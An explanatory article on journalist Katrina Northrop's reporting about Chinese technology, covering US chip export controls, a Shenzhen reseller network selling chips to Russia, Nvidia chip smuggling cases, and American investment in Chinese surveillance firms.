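# Katrina Northrop's reporting on Chinese technology, chips and US-China policy

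## Who Katrina Northrop is and what her reporting covers

Katrina Northrop is an American journalist who reports on Chinese business and technology and on the trade, financial ties and rivalry between China and the United States. She worked first at The Wire China, an online magazine in New York, moved to The Washington Post in August 2024 and joined The Wall Street Journal in June 2026. Her technology stories mostly cover how restricted American chips reach Chinese and other buyers, who owns and finances Chinese technology firms, and how China is doing in the competition over chips and artificial intelligence.

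She studied international development at Brown University, with a focus on China. She then earned a master's degree in global affairs at Tsinghua University in Beijing as a Schwarzman Scholar, on a fellowship for graduates from China and abroad. Her staff biography at The Wire China, *Katrina Northrop*, also lists work in The New York Times, The Atlantic, The Providence Journal and SupChina, a news site about China.

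In 2023 the Society of Publishers in Asia (SOPA), which runs the region's best-known journalism prizes, gave her its award for young journalists. The winning entry, "The $50 Million Question", was about the Las Vegas casino owner Steve Wynn and the obscure local partners behind the land deals that took him into Macau. She spent about six months on the two-part story, according to Scott's *A Rare Gem*, a profile of the magazine for Hong Kong's press club. In *The SOPA 2023 Awards for Editorial Excellence* (2023), the judges praised her "diligent, organized and often-audacious reporting" on money and power. She also asks who is behind a company and where its money comes from in much of her work on technology.

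Northrop was a China correspondent at the Post, and the Journal hired her to cover China as well (Roush, 2026, *WSJ hires Northrop to cover China*). Her pieces most relevant to technology include an investigation of the firms Winninc and AOOK, stories on the American investment firm KKR and on Alibaba founder Jack Ma, and a 2026 report from an AI conference in China.

Northrop is a reporter who publishes what she has found and what other people think of it. The opinions experts give in her articles are their own. She is not known for any stated position on the risks of AI, and her choice of subjects is not evidence of one, since a journalist who writes about smuggled chips may privately think export controls are too weak, too strong or irrelevant.

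### The Wire China and WireScreen

David Barboza, who won two Pulitzer Prizes while he was Shanghai correspondent of The New York Times, launched The Wire China in April 2020. It is a weekly with 45 issues a year, each built around a cover story of about 3,000 words, and most of it is behind a paywall. The staff cover China largely from outside the country, partly because the magazine focuses on Chinese business abroad and foreign business in China, and partly because foreign reporters now find it very hard to work freely there. The Wire China's *About Us* says writers should ideally do at least 25 interviews before starting on a cover story, while Scott gives the minimum as 20. The editors also discourage anonymous sources, and they print links and footnotes so that readers can see where the information came from.

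The magazine's parent company, The Wire Digital, also owns WireScreen, a database of Chinese company ownership. The idea came from Barboza's best-known work, an investigation of the hidden wealth of the family of Wen Jiabao, then China's premier, which he based largely on corporate filings that anyone could have requested. According to its *About Us* page, WireScreen collects business registrations, shareholder disclosures, procurement notices, patents, court filings and penalty records in the original language.

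The value comes from connecting these records. Suppose a small trading company in Hong Kong orders American electronics. Its registration lists one shareholder, a firm in Shenzhen. That firm's filing lists a majority owner, and a procurement notice from another city shows that owner selling equipment to the Chinese military. All three documents are public, but none would alarm a supplier on its own. A reporter might need weeks to find them all, while WireScreen's staff promise the same chain in seconds, with every link traceable to its source document.

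The Wire Digital has an obvious conflict of interest to manage because its reporters rely on WireScreen, a product the company also sells. According to its *Conflict of Interest Statement* (2024), the magazine and WireScreen have separate employees and management, the magazine's journalists do not know who WireScreen's customers are or how they use the service, and WireScreen's staff have no influence over coverage. The statement also allows writers to report on anyone, including the company's own investors. It is dated 10 June 2024, about two months before Northrop left, so it is weaker evidence of the arrangements in place when she wrote her earlier stories.

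The magazine and WireScreen have separate staff, but their finances are linked. Barboza wrote early on, in *A News Startup Focuses on Making a Business out of Reporting*, that he hoped the data side would deepen the journalism and eventually finance it. By 2023 Scott was describing WireScreen as the "core of the company", a business that supplied the magazine's writers with information and helped pay its bills. Barboza is WireScreen's chief executive. Its customers include national-security staff in federal agencies, defence contractors, and companies that have to comply with export controls and sanctions, and its advisory board now includes a former senior CIA analyst and a former acting assistant secretary of defence. These people have a professional interest in hidden Chinese ownership, so a story that exposes it also demonstrates WireScreen's product, whatever the reporter intended. Stricter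 American rules presumably bring WireScreen more business.

None of this is a reason to think that any particular finding of Northrop's is false. The conflict matters more for which stories a newsroom chooses to spend six months on than for whether a shareholder's name is right, because a rival reporter who reads Chinese can check the name against the same registration. The limits of these records are a more practical concern. A filing shows who held shares on paper on a certain date, but not whether a shipment took place or whether an owner knew about it. Where one of her investigations uses WireScreen to link two companies, the accusation of wrongdoing has to rest on other evidence, such as trade data, court papers or interviews. The corporate tie ended when she moved to the Post.

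### What the controls cover

An AI chip is a processor, such as Nvidia's, built to train or run large AI models. Training a model means adjusting its billions of internal numbers until it performs well, and running it means using the finished model. Both consist mostly of multiplying very large tables of numbers. An AI chip does many of these multiplications at once, with fast memory beside the processor to supply the data. The same chip can recommend videos or help design a weapon, so it is "dual-use", meaning it has both civilian and military uses.

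An export control is a government rule that bans the sale of certain goods or technology abroad or requires a license for it. In the United States, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the Commerce Department, writes and enforces these rules. Its main powers come from a 2018 law. The bureau's *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates* (2026) explains that this law covers exports, re-exports from one foreign country to another, and transfers within a foreign country. This reach matters because the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC makes Nvidia's most powerful chips. The sale of a server full of them can break American law even if the server travels from Taiwan to Malaysia and on to Shanghai without entering the United States.

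Some export controls depend on the product and where it is going. A chip above a certain performance level, for example, needs a licence for China, whoever the buyer is. The Commerce Department's Entity List instead names specific foreign firms to which nobody may export American goods without a special licence. Because the list identifies firms by name, a listed firm can get around it by buying through a subsidiary with a different name.

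In September 2025 BIS tried to close that gap with what lawyers call the Affiliates Rule, which extended the restrictions to companies at least half owned by listed firms. Exporters suddenly had to know who owned their customers, which is what WireScreen's staff research. About six weeks later, in November 2025, Washington suspended the rule for a year, and in exchange China suspended its own new export controls on rare earths, a group of metals that electronics makers need, according to Squire Patton Boggs' *BIS Issues One-Year Suspension of Affiliates Rule Expansion*. BIS has since extended the suspension to 10 January 2027. For now, a subsidiary that is not itself on the list generally escapes the list's restrictions, though other controls may still apply to the sale.

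### American chip controls on China, 2022 to 2026

Washington has changed its chip rules so often that the legality of a sale can depend on the month it took place, so readers of Northrop's investigations need to know when each sale happened.

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) issued the first broad export controls on 7 October 2022, covering advanced computing chips, computers containing them, and equipment for making semiconductors. It tightened them a year later in *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023). Since then, the main limit has been on a chip's total processing performance, which is the number of trillions of operations it can perform per second multiplied by the length in bits of the numbers it handles. A chip that scores 4,800 or more needs a licence for China, and another test covers smaller chips with high performance for their area. Nvidia designed the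 H20 for the Chinese market to stay under the limit. It performs about 296 trillion operations per second on 8-bit numbers, for a score of roughly 2,400. The far more powerful H200 scores nearly 16,000.

In December 2024 the Bureau of Industry and Security extended the controls to certain high-bandwidth memory, the fast stacked memory that AI chips depend on, and added more firms to the Entity List. In January 2025 the outgoing Biden administration published the AI Diffusion Rule, a plan to require licenses for exporting AI chips to most of the world. The Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce the new requirements.

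By then the Trump administration had already tightened the rules on China. In April 2025 it halted sales of the H20, which Nvidia had designed to comply with US export rules, but three months later it told Nvidia that shipments could resume (Becher, *Trump Lifted the AI Chip Ban on China*). In December 2025 President Trump went further and said he would allow sales of the H200 to approved Chinese customers. He had met the Chinese leader, Xi Jinping, that autumn, and Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, had lobbied for months.

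The conditions followed in a January 2026 rule (Federal Register, 2026). BIS would consider applications case by case. A maker could ship no more than half as many of a given chip to China and Macau as it shipped to customers in the United States. Buyers had to screen their users to prevent barred parties from accessing the chips remotely, and an independent laboratory had to examine every shipment before it left American territory. Chips made in Taiwan therefore had to pass through the United States first, and the government charged a 25 per cent import tariff on them.

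Far fewer chips went to China than this suggests. In July 2026 Jeffrey Kessler, the Commerce official in charge of export controls, told Congress that there had been "minimal exports" of H200s so far (AsiaOne, *US official says Nvidia has begun shipping powerful H200 AI chips*, 2026). By then the obstacle was largely the Chinese government, which wanted Chinese companies to depend less on American technology. In August China let in its first H200s, for Tencent and TikTok's owner, ByteDance. Each company's American licence was thought to allow up to 100,000 chips, but most of them had to stay outside the mainland (James, *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses*, 2026).

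Chinese companies can also use chips that never enter China by renting time on them in a data centre abroad. Since 2023, BIS had required a licence for chip sales to any firm with its headquarters or ultimate parent in China, wherever the firm took delivery, and on 31 May 2026 it issued guidance to remind exporters of this. Greenberg Traurig's *Enforcement Pause Has Limits* explains that exporters needed reminding because the requirement still applied after the decision not to enforce the AI Diffusion Rule. But the requirement covered only sales, so it did not apply when a Chinese company rented chips from a Malaysian or Singaporean operator.

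On 16 November 2026 the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) issued a rule to restrict Chinese companies' renting of advanced chips, and it took effect three days later. According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), advanced chips now need a licence if they are for a data centre that provides "significant" computing power to companies with a Chinese headquarters or parent. Shipments to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil also need one, because buyers there might pass the chips on, though many American-owned operations are exempt. Unusually, BIS credits the drafting to the Treasury and the National Security Council in *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026). Days earlier, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had complained that the Commerce Department was slow to restrict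 chip exports to Megaspeed, a Singapore company suspected of diverting Nvidia chips to China, the Associated Press reported in *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access to American AI* (2026). Huang had just resigned as Nvidia's chief executive after scrutiny of his ties to a former head of Megaspeed.

On 17 November his interim successor, Colette Kress, told investors that Nvidia had stopped shipping its licensed chips to China. She gave no reason and did not say whether the halt was permanent. Nvidia had sold $2.4 billion worth of them there in the quarter to 25 October. AsiaOne's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026), a Reuters story, adds that several large Chinese internet companies had each obtained about 10,000 H200s in recent months, and that about 600,000 more were in Hong Kong while Beijing withheld approval for large-scale imports. These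 figures are hard to reconcile, because $2.4 billion spread over 600,000 chips is $4,000 each, a small fraction of an H200's price. Either most of that stock is not included in the quarter's sales or the estimate is too high.

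## How chips evade export controls

Northrop's most detailed investigation of sanctions evasion is "The Sanctions Sieve", which The Wire China published in April 2023. It covers ordinary chips going to Russia rather than AI chips going to China. She found that two Chinese resellers on the American blacklist belonged to a network with at least four companies that were not on it, and that most of the network was selling chips to Russia.

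After Russia invaded Ukraine in February 2022, the United States restricted sales of essentially all American semiconductors to Russia. Within a month, global chip exports to Russia fell by more than 70 per cent, according to Silverado Policy Accelerator, a think tank in Washington. Chinese traders then filled much of the gap. In June 2022 the Commerce Department put Winninc Electronics, a reseller in Shenzhen, on its Entity List. Seven months later it added AOOK Technology, also in Shenzhen. It accused both companies of supporting Russia's military and defence industry.

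### How Northrop linked the six companies

Northrop used WireScreen ownership data, Hong Kong company records, website registrations and addresses. Three private individuals, referred to here as A, B and C, kept appearing as shareholders.

| Company | On the Entity List in April 2023? | Owner or founder | Exports to Russia in customs data? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Winninc Electronics | Yes, since June 2022 | A | Yes |
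| Wynn Electronics | No | A | Yes |
| Shenzhen Wynn Electronics | No | B (99 per cent) | Yes |
| Kelly Electronic Components | No | B | None found |
| AOOK Technology | Yes, since January 2023 | C | Yes |
| WinQ Electronics | No | C | Yes |

Records other than ownership link the three pairs of companies. AOOK's website had the same Chinese government permit number as Shenzhen Wynn's, which connects C's companies to B's. C's LinkedIn page listed a job as manager of Wynn Electronics and work at Winninc, which connects C to A's companies. Winninc had once traded as Wynn Electronics, according to its Hong Kong records.

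All six companies worked out of the same Shenzhen high-rise, and their websites advertised much the same products in nearly the same words. The shared permit number and owners are much harder to explain as coincidence than the shared address, since Shenzhen is full of electronics traders. The companies repeatedly hung up when called. C, whose email address was on Wynn Electronics' website, denied any knowledge of the companies in response to written questions. The Commerce Department would not say whether it knew about the four unlisted companies.

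None of these records could show that anyone had shipped anything, so Northrop used Russian customs data from Import Genius, a company that sells trade records.

### How much the network sold

The network exported at least $2.5 million worth of goods to Russia in 2022, including nearly $500,000 in November and December. Sales in those two months averaged about $250,000 a month, compared with a monthly average of roughly $208,000 for the whole year, so they had not collapsed five months after Winninc's listing. Winninc had been the network's biggest exporter to Russia before the listing, but by November its unlisted sister company, Wynn Electronics, had taken its place. The customs data ended in December 2022, a month before AOOK's listing, so they don't cover the effect of that second listing.

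China and Hong Kong together supplied 27 per cent of Russia's chip imports in 2021 and about 88 per cent by the time Northrop wrote. Chinese sales grew over this period, so the rise can't be explained only by other countries selling less. Carnegie Endowment's *Hong Kong’s Technology Lifeline to Russia* (2023), citing an analysis of Russian customs data, puts China's chip exports to Russia at $200 million in 2021 and well over $500 million in 2022. The network is a useful illustration of a method, but it was never a main channel. Its $2.5 million is 0.5 per cent of $500 million. Several of its companies are registered in Hong Kong, which the same analysis counts separately at about $400 million, and including that amount lowers the share to below 0.3 per cent.

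The true figure may be higher, because Northrop counted only direct trade between China and Russia. Other reporting at the time suggested that many Chinese goods were reaching Russia through Turkey and the United Arab Emirates.

She also could not establish what the chips were for. Most of Wynn Electronics' shipments in the last two months of 2022 went to PERCo, a Saint Petersburg maker of security equipment that had taken part in exhibitions linked to the Russian military. Nobody has shown that PERCo put these components into weapons. Many of the chips were of a kind used in microwaves and laptop chargers, but the Royal United Services Institute, a British defence think tank, has found many of the same chips in Russian drones and navigation systems. This mix of civilian and military uses makes them hard to control. American export controls covered only 18 per cent of the components the institute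 examined in 27 Russian weapon systems.

The resellers' websites prominently advertised Texas Instruments and Analog Devices, which made a quarter of the chips in the weapons the institute analysed. But the trade data showed no direct exports from the United States to the network, so other traders had probably resold the chips first, or factories outside the United States had made them. Texas Instruments told Northrop that it had stopped selling to Russia at the end of February 2022. Kevin Wolf, an export-control lawyer who used to work at BIS, said a company must look for warning signs but is not legally responsible for what happens "three layers down".

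### Why listing companies one by one falls short

The experts in the article describe American officials as playing whack-a-mole. A listing applies only to the company it names, a new company costs little to set up, and the company's home government does not help. If this is all true, the trade will move to new companies faster than officials can list them.

In 2023 a listing applied only to the named company. American rules already restricted sales of American chips to Russia, whoever the seller was, so the listing's purpose was to stop suppliers from selling to Winninc. The network needed only an unlisted sister company, which could still buy from any supplier that did not know where the chips would end up.

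Wolf agreed that controls would never be perfect but did not think this made listing pointless. He said officials keep adding names as they learn of them, including from reporters, and that they need "enforcement and coordination". The difficulty is that new companies can appear faster than officials list them. C set up WinQ the month after Winninc's listing, while the Commerce Department took seven months to list AOOK.

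Gregory Allen of the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), another Washington think tank, pointed out that an established Chinese company has a lot to lose from illegal trade, whereas a company created for the purpose can close and reopen with the same staff. The ease of starting a new company matters less in this case than this suggests, because the network already had a replacement for Winninc. Wynn Electronics, which took over from it, was advertising for Russian customers on Facebook in 2016 and had a stand at a Moscow chip fair in 2017.

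Matthew Klein, an economics writer who tracks trade with Russia, was more hopeful. He thought that a Chinese company forced to choose between Russia's small market and the markets of America, Europe and Asia would readily give up Russia. This is persuasive for a large manufacturer. The same pressure might even have worked on the Winninc network, which sold to many countries, but only if Washington could threaten the owners with losing all their other business. Washington instead listed one company at a time, so the owners never had to choose.

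The evidence on host governments is stronger. Ivan Kanapathy, a former White House official, told Northrop that export controls usually depend on a cooperative foreign government and that China was either encouraging evasion or ignoring it. Hong Kong's leader, John Lee, said in October 2022 that the city had no legal duty to enforce "unilateral sanctions". Singapore, like Hong Kong, is a busy trading port, but its government banned electronics exports to Russia, and its chip exports there fell to a negligible level, according to the Carnegie Endowment. The United Arab Emirates refused to crack down, and its microchip exports to Russia rose fifteenfold. Beijing's attitude does not make the network a state project, though, since WireScreen's data showed no state ownership in any of the six companies.

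### The Treasury's harsher list

The Treasury's list of Specially Designated Nationals and Blocked Persons, or SDN list, is a stronger tool than the Entity List, which restricts what a company can buy. The SDN list cuts people and companies off from the American financial system. It can stop a company from being paid in dollars, and most companies would not survive that. In his 2022 explainer *Making Sense of Sanctions*, Northrop's colleague Eliot Chen warned that headlines tend to call all such measures "sanctions" although they differ widely in severity.

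The SDN list also covers any company in which a listed person or company owns 50 per cent or more. If the Treasury had listed only Winninc and AOOK, the other four companies would have escaped, because Winninc and AOOK did not own them. Listing A, B and C instead would probably have covered all six, along with any company the three later founded and kept at least half of. The obvious way to avoid this would be to register the next company in a relative's name.

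The Affiliates Rule, the 50 per cent rule that the Bureau of Industry and Security has suspended, would probably also have missed these sister companies, because they shared owners but had no listed parent.

Emily Kilcrease, a former American trade official at the Center for a New American Security, told Northrop that if a tool is not stopping the behaviour, officials have to consider a harsher one, as they eventually did with Iran. Wolf compared SDN listings to antibiotics, which stop working if doctors overuse them. If Washington listed Chinese companies freely, more of them would learn to do business without dollars, and the threat would weaken. His objection is weaker against listing three little-known traders than against listing large companies or whole industries, although there may be thousands of traders like them.

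Three years later, researchers at the Committee for Freedom in Hong Kong Foundation, an advocacy group, recommended targeting people for much the same reason. ICIJ, a consortium of investigative journalists, reported their findings on seven traders in Hong Kong and mainland China that had supplied Russia without being sanctioned. One of them, with its sister company in Shenzhen, handled nearly $28 million of technology between 2022 and 2024. The researchers want governments to stop the people behind such businesses from forming new companies or using unsanctioned ones in the same group.

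### From ordinary chips to AI chips

Northrop is not known to have investigated AI-chip smuggling at the Post or the Journal, and her colleagues wrote The Wire China's main articles on the subject. "The AI Lockout" (Chen, 2023) described how a Commerce Department letter in August 2022 halted Nvidia's sales of its A100 chip to China and put almost $400 million of the company's revenue at risk. Chen's "Chasing the Chip Smugglers", published in The Wire China in early 2026, follows one American smuggling case from the first order to the arrests.

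According to his plea agreement, a Houston businessman used a shell company to order more than 7,000 Nvidia H100 and H200 chips from the computer maker Lenovo for about $160 million. He told Lenovo that the first batch was for an American customer, but it went to a company in Shenzhen by way of Singapore and Hong Kong. In February 2025 BIS agents stopped a second batch in Atlanta. Investigators say the smugglers then turned to warehouses around New York, where workers covered Nvidia's labels with the invented brand name "SANDKYAN" and sent the boxes to Canada as "adapters".

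In May, after a tip, BIS quietly removed chips from a warehouse in New Jersey. The smugglers thought the chips had been stolen and paid a $1 million ransom into a government-controlled account. The businessman pleaded guilty, and two other men pleaded not guilty. In *U.S. Authorities Shut Down Major China-Linked AI Tech Smuggling Network*, the Department of Justice put the value of the seized Nvidia products and cash at more than $50 million.

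The buyer of the second batch was a Hong Kong company with one shareholder on paper. Chen connected it to a logistics company in Shenzhen through the email address behind its website and a supplier's regulatory filing. The two companies had no ownership link, so even a working 50 per cent rule would not have covered the buyer. In July 2026, another Wire China reporter, Noah Berman, reported a similar connection among Nvidia's more than 120 listed partners in China. One partner's website permit number belonged to Hygon, a chip company on the Entity List. At least 23 partners had won contracts to supply organisations with ties to China's military. These contracts raise questions about Nvidia's vetting but do not prove smuggling, because many did not mention Nvidia products and they do not show that the partners delivered anything.

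Shell companies and false paperwork work for both ordinary chips and banned AI chips, but the two trades differ in how the chips are obtained and how much they cost. A reseller in Shenzhen can legally buy an ordinary chip on the world's largest chip market and then send it to Russia. A banned AI chip has to leave the legal supply chain before it reaches China, so someone usually has to lie to a manufacturer or server maker about the buyer. AI chips are also far more expensive. In the Houston case, the first 60 circuit boards held up to eight chips each and cost $10.8 million, or at least $22,500 a chip. The Winninc network's entire recorded trade with Russia in 2022 was worth about as much as 110 chips at that price.

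High prices attract smugglers, but large orders are easier to notice. According to Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026), a Chinese appliance company's $120 million order was big enough to trigger an inspection by Nvidia staff.

Epoch AI, a research group, estimates that smugglers had brought the equivalent of 660,000 H100 chips into China by the end of 2025, about a third of the country's AI computing power. Its 90 per cent range is 290,000 to 1.6 million. The researchers combined two estimates. For the first, about 530,000, they added up the chips that prosecutors and journalists say had gone missing, lowered the total to account for false or exaggerated claims, and raised it to account for undetected smuggling. For the second, about 700,000, they estimated how many dealers were selling banned chips inside China and how many chips each one sold.

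The largest uncertainty is how much smuggling goes undetected. Epoch's researchers could not rule out a detection rate of either 80 per cent or 10 per cent. Total smuggling would be a quarter larger than the amount found at the first rate, and ten times that amount at the second.

Two companies, neither of which resembles the Winninc network, account for almost nine-tenths of the computing power in Epoch's list of alleged diversions. One is Supermicro, an American server maker. Prosecutors accuse its employees of sending $2.5 billion worth of servers to a front company that passed many of them on to China, although the indictment specifically traces only $510 million worth there. The other is Megaspeed, in Singapore, which imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips. Nvidia counted only about 86,000 at Megaspeed's sites. The missing 50,000 may be in China, but Epoch allows for the possibility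 that none are. If these allegations are right, checking a few large buyers would stop more chips than chasing hundreds of small traders.

### Renting chips abroad

Epoch's estimate leaves out chips that Chinese companies rent in foreign data centres. Until November 2026, American rules generally allowed a Chinese AI company to rent chips in Malaysia, so it didn't need a shell company or false labels to use them.

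The rule BIS issued that month covers data centres that provide "significant" computing power to Chinese companies or their subsidiaries. According to Morrison Foerster, this means more than 12 million points of total processing performance, or roughly 750 H200 chips. BIS adds up the computing power of data centres that are networked to work as one, so an operator cannot avoid the limit by splitting its Chinese customers between two linked buildings. Data centres that were already over the limit have until mid-February 2027 to get a licence.

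The rule makes ownership important again, because a Chinese developer could rent through a Singapore company and the operator would have to identify its real parent, which may be hard to trace. The limit also appears to apply separately to each unlinked data centre, so a customer might split its work among several, although training a large model that way would be difficult.

### Whether BIS can enforce the rules

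When Northrop wrote about Winninc, BIS had around 550 staff to cover the whole world. It had added about 150 Chinese companies to the Entity List since the start of the Biden administration, and about 450 Russian and Belarusian ones since the invasion of Ukraine. A CSIS report said BIS analysts typically worked with Google searches and Microsoft Excel, and proposed giving the bureau another $44 million a year, an increase of 23 per cent. In March 2023 the Commerce Department and the Treasury had warned exporters to look out for several closely held companies at one address. The Winninc network fitted that description, and Northrop's magazine found it using a good database.

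BIS employees have been leaving steadily since the start of 2025, and the Trump administration forced out two officials who worked on limiting China's technology, as Chen noted in The Wire China. The bureau still wins large cases. In February 2026 it announced a $252 million penalty against Applied Materials, an American maker of chipmaking equipment, for illegally shipping $126 million of equipment to China through a Korean subsidiary, Fortune (2026) reported. But Applied Materials has a business in the United States that BIS can threaten. Resellers who can close one company and open another have much less to fear, as Allen said in 2023.

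On 23 November 2026 BIS added Megaspeed and six other companies in Singapore, Malaysia and Thailand to the Entity List. It listed them together and named an alias that two of them used, so sister companies could not simply take over the orders, which had been a weakness of the Winninc listing. BIS cited a "significant risk" of diversion but did not say that any had occurred, according to Bot Mutiny's *Commerce Adds Megaspeed and Six Other Companies to Entity List* (2026). Megaspeed has said it conducted "lawful business". By then Jensen Huang, who had resigned as Nvidia's chief executive over his ties to a former Megaspeed executive, was back in the job, according to The Straits Times' *US blacklists S'pore-based chip firm Megaspeed linked to Nvidia scandal* (2026).

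More analysts might not have sped up the listing. Rhodium Group's December 2026 research note *Recursive Self-Denial* cites reports that the Commerce Department paused its Megaspeed investigation after Nvidia's top lawyer contacted BIS, and that it held up the listing for months while Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and others pressed for it. If those reports are right, officials already knew which company to look at, and the delay came from their superiors or from Nvidia's influence.

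## Who finances and owns Chinese technology firms

Export controls restrict what American companies sell to China, but Americans can also help Chinese technology firms by investing in them, which officials call outbound investment. Northrop has investigated an American firm that owned much of a Chinese company, another that sold equipment to the Chinese police, and a Chinese financier who hid his stakes behind other people's names. An owner can appoint directors and ask what the company is building. A seller has less control after the sale, but it knows who its customer is. If an investor hides a stake, even the company's other shareholders may not know who the investor is.

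### KKR's stake in Cue

KKR is an American private equity firm. It pools money from pension funds and other investors, buys companies and tries to sell them at a profit. In March 2018, it announced that it was combining four Chinese digital marketing businesses into one company, Cue (KKR, 2018). Northrop's "The Surveillance Stake", published in February 2022, examined how Cue had come to promote its ties to China's surveillance apparatus.

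In March 2020 the town of Shuxin, near Shanghai, announced that it would put Cue's "All-in-One Machine" in its government buildings to help control Covid-19, The Wire China reported. The machine was black and on wheels, with a screen and a camera at eye level. Courtney Alexander, an analyst at the United Food and Commercial Workers union, described its functions to Congress in *Testimony of Courtney Alexander* (2022). It took the temperature of passers-by, recognised their faces and combined this with identity data to track where they had been in the past 14 days and who had been with them. Cue also advertised that the machine could send an alert when it recognised someone on a blacklist and help prevent "incidents involving mass gathering". These descriptions come from Cue's marketing and may be exaggerated.

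In an April 2020 press release, Cue named a government laboratory in Zhuhai as a joint developer of the machine. The laboratory belongs to a research institute of the Ministry of Public Security, which runs China's police. The laboratory confirmed to Northrop's magazine by email that it had "at one time collaborated with Cue" and a Cue subsidiary.

KKR and Cue denied the collaboration. KKR (2022) told the magazine that, to its knowledge, Cue had developed the machine in-house without the laboratory. The laboratory's email does not quite refute this, because Cue and the laboratory could have worked together on something else. But Cue's press release was about this machine, so if KKR is right, Cue published a false account of its own product while KKR controlled it. That is possible, since a marketing company might exaggerate a loose connection to a prestigious laboratory.

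KKR also described itself as a minority investor. This was true when the article came out, but KKR had owned most of Cue until 1 November 2021, and its executives had held most of the board seats. KKR said that, to its knowledge, Cue had done no development work for "Safe Campus", a government surveillance project. But a 2019 Chinese news report, which Alexander cites, said that a separate company belonging to Cue's chief executive took part in the project. KKR had listed this company as an indirect subsidiary in a German regulatory filing.

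After the magazine approached Cue, the company removed web pages about the laboratory and the machine's facial recognition, as well as a video of a prototype self-driving vehicle that it had called suitable for police and military use. The union's press release, *Pension Funds Should Divest of Cue Group Owned in KKR Fund* (2022), accuses both KKR and Cue of removing references to the collaboration, but Alexander's more detailed testimony names only Cue.

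### The union's part in the story

Alexander cited Northrop's article when she testified to a House of Representatives subcommittee on 15 November 2022. Her union, which represents supermarket workers, had long-standing grievances with KKR over the firm's consolidation of the grocery industry, according to Harris (2022), a reporter at The American Prospect.

The union had also found the story first. Alexander told Benefits Canada, a trade magazine about pensions, that her colleagues came across Cue while looking into food companies owned by the same KKR fund. A reporter then investigated what they found. The testimony does not independently confirm Northrop's article, because both draw partly on the same research. The magazine's main addition was the email from the laboratory, which had no obvious reason to help an American union.

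The union's interest explains why it investigated KKR but does not make its evidence false. Anyone can check the German filing and the Singapore company accounts that Alexander cites. Cue's deleted web pages are harder to check because readers have to rely on the union's saved copies and translations.

Alexander also told Congress that "surveillance pays". KKR's fund had invested $126 million in Cue. Four years later, it received a $235 million dividend after selling part of the company and valued its remaining stake at $215 million. Together, the dividend and stake were worth more than three and a half times the original investment. The figures do not separate surveillance from advertising, so the machine may have contributed very little to that return.

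### Whether investors share responsibility

The argument against KKR is that it financed and controlled Cue, that Cue helped the police develop surveillance technology, that the police use such technology to abuse people's rights, and that KKR knew this or should have known. A corporate ethics expert quoted in Northrop's article said there could hardly be a "more direct line" from an investment to human rights violations.

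KKR's control of Cue in 2020 is well documented, as is the institute's role in policing. In 2015 the institute announced that it had built video and data systems with the police authority in Xinjiang, the region where China has detained perhaps one million people. The US Treasury later sanctioned that authority over human rights violations. Critics say Cue's machine came out of the partnership. This is disputed, but Cue's own press release supports their claim.

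The link to actual abuses is much weaker. Alexander told Congress that the union had no information that anyone had used Cue's technology in Xinjiang or for human rights violations. Jeffrey Stoff, a former American official who worked on protecting technology, told Northrop that even a temperature scanner "can be easily diverted" and that investors should assume this will happen. That risk is a good reason not to build such a machine with the police, but it does little to justify holding KKR responsible for abuses that nobody has identified.

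KKR says it investigates companies before investing and monitors them afterwards. It told the union that it screens every investment for privacy, surveillance and geopolitical risks, with help from a team led by David Petraeus, the retired general. Alexander replied that KKR had either missed what Cue was advertising on its own website or had known and invested anyway. KKR had its own executives on Cue's board and could easily have asked about the claim. It might also have looked into it and decided that it was empty marketing, although its statement does not mention doing so.

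The pension funds had far less control. Twelve public funds had money in the KKR fund, led by the Washington State Investment Board with $500 million. When the union asked them to divest from Cue, some replied they could not pull out of a single company, and one said it relied on the federal government to flag dangerous investments. They could still refuse to invest in KKR's future funds, as the union urged Washington State to do in June 2022.

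### American rules on outbound investment

When Northrop's article appeared, an executive order banned Americans from trading certain securities of companies tied to China's military or its surveillance technology. The order did not cover Cue, a private company, because it applied only to publicly traded securities. Members of both houses of Congress had also proposed limiting American investment in China through a government review of outbound investment.

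The union asked Congress to make private equity firms publicly disclose all their investments in countries that raise national-security concerns. Alexander noted that Germany, Singapore and China already required the disclosures that had exposed Cue's ownership. Jeff Ferry, an economist at a group that favours separating the US and Chinese economies, wanted restrictions that would also cover private funds. According to the House Committee on Financial Services transcript *Investing in Our Rivals* (2022), he said the Commerce Department's Entity List had more than 1,100 Chinese companies on it, while the Treasury's investment list had only a couple of dozen. Americans could therefore invest in many companies to which they could not freely sell chips.

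Anthony Gonzalez, the only Republican to question the witnesses, said his party was divided. Some Republicans thought open capital markets were a great American advantage and that foreign policy should not interfere with them. Gonzalez suspected most Americans would not want their pensions invested in hostile companies, and asked whether the union's own pension money was in China. Alexander did not know the full extent of its investments but said the union had tried to avoid funds that invest there.

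In January 2024 another House committee, the Committee on Foreign Affairs, held a hearing on American capital and China's military and technological development, titled *Examining the Flow of U.S. Money Into China's Military Might* (2024). The United States has since adopted outbound investment regulations. A House hearing record from the Congress that began in January 2025 includes a law firm's paper on the lessons of the regulations' first six months. Lawmakers had heard about Northrop's investigation by then, but the proposals for a review predated her article, and there is no evidence that it led to the regulations.

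Cue's shift into surveillance would be hard to catch under any rule that checks an investment only when it is made. In 2017 KKR was backing an advertising business, and the surveillance machine came more than two years later. Regular disclosure, as the union proposed, would be more likely to reveal such a change.

### Selling DNA machines to the police

Limits on investment do not stop a company from selling its product to the Chinese police. The Wire China's *Should U.S. biotech companies be allowed to sell to China's police force* (2024), the online version of Northrop's "The DNA Distortion", opens in Xiamen, China, in December 2019, with Richard Selden, the founder of the American company ANDE, demonstrating the company's rapid DNA testing machine on stage. ANDE promised a "faster way to a safer world", and it sold the machine to China's police and public security apparatus, according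 to The Wire China.

By then the Chinese police had been collecting DNA on a huge scale for two years. *Mass DNA Collection in the Tibet Autonomous Region* (2022), from the University of Toronto research group Citizen Lab, describes a national database with DNA samples and family records for 35 to 70 million men. Local police drew up family trees of men who shared a surname and then took samples. The Y chromosome passes from father to son almost unchanged, so a sample from one man can help the police find his male relatives, including those who never gave one.

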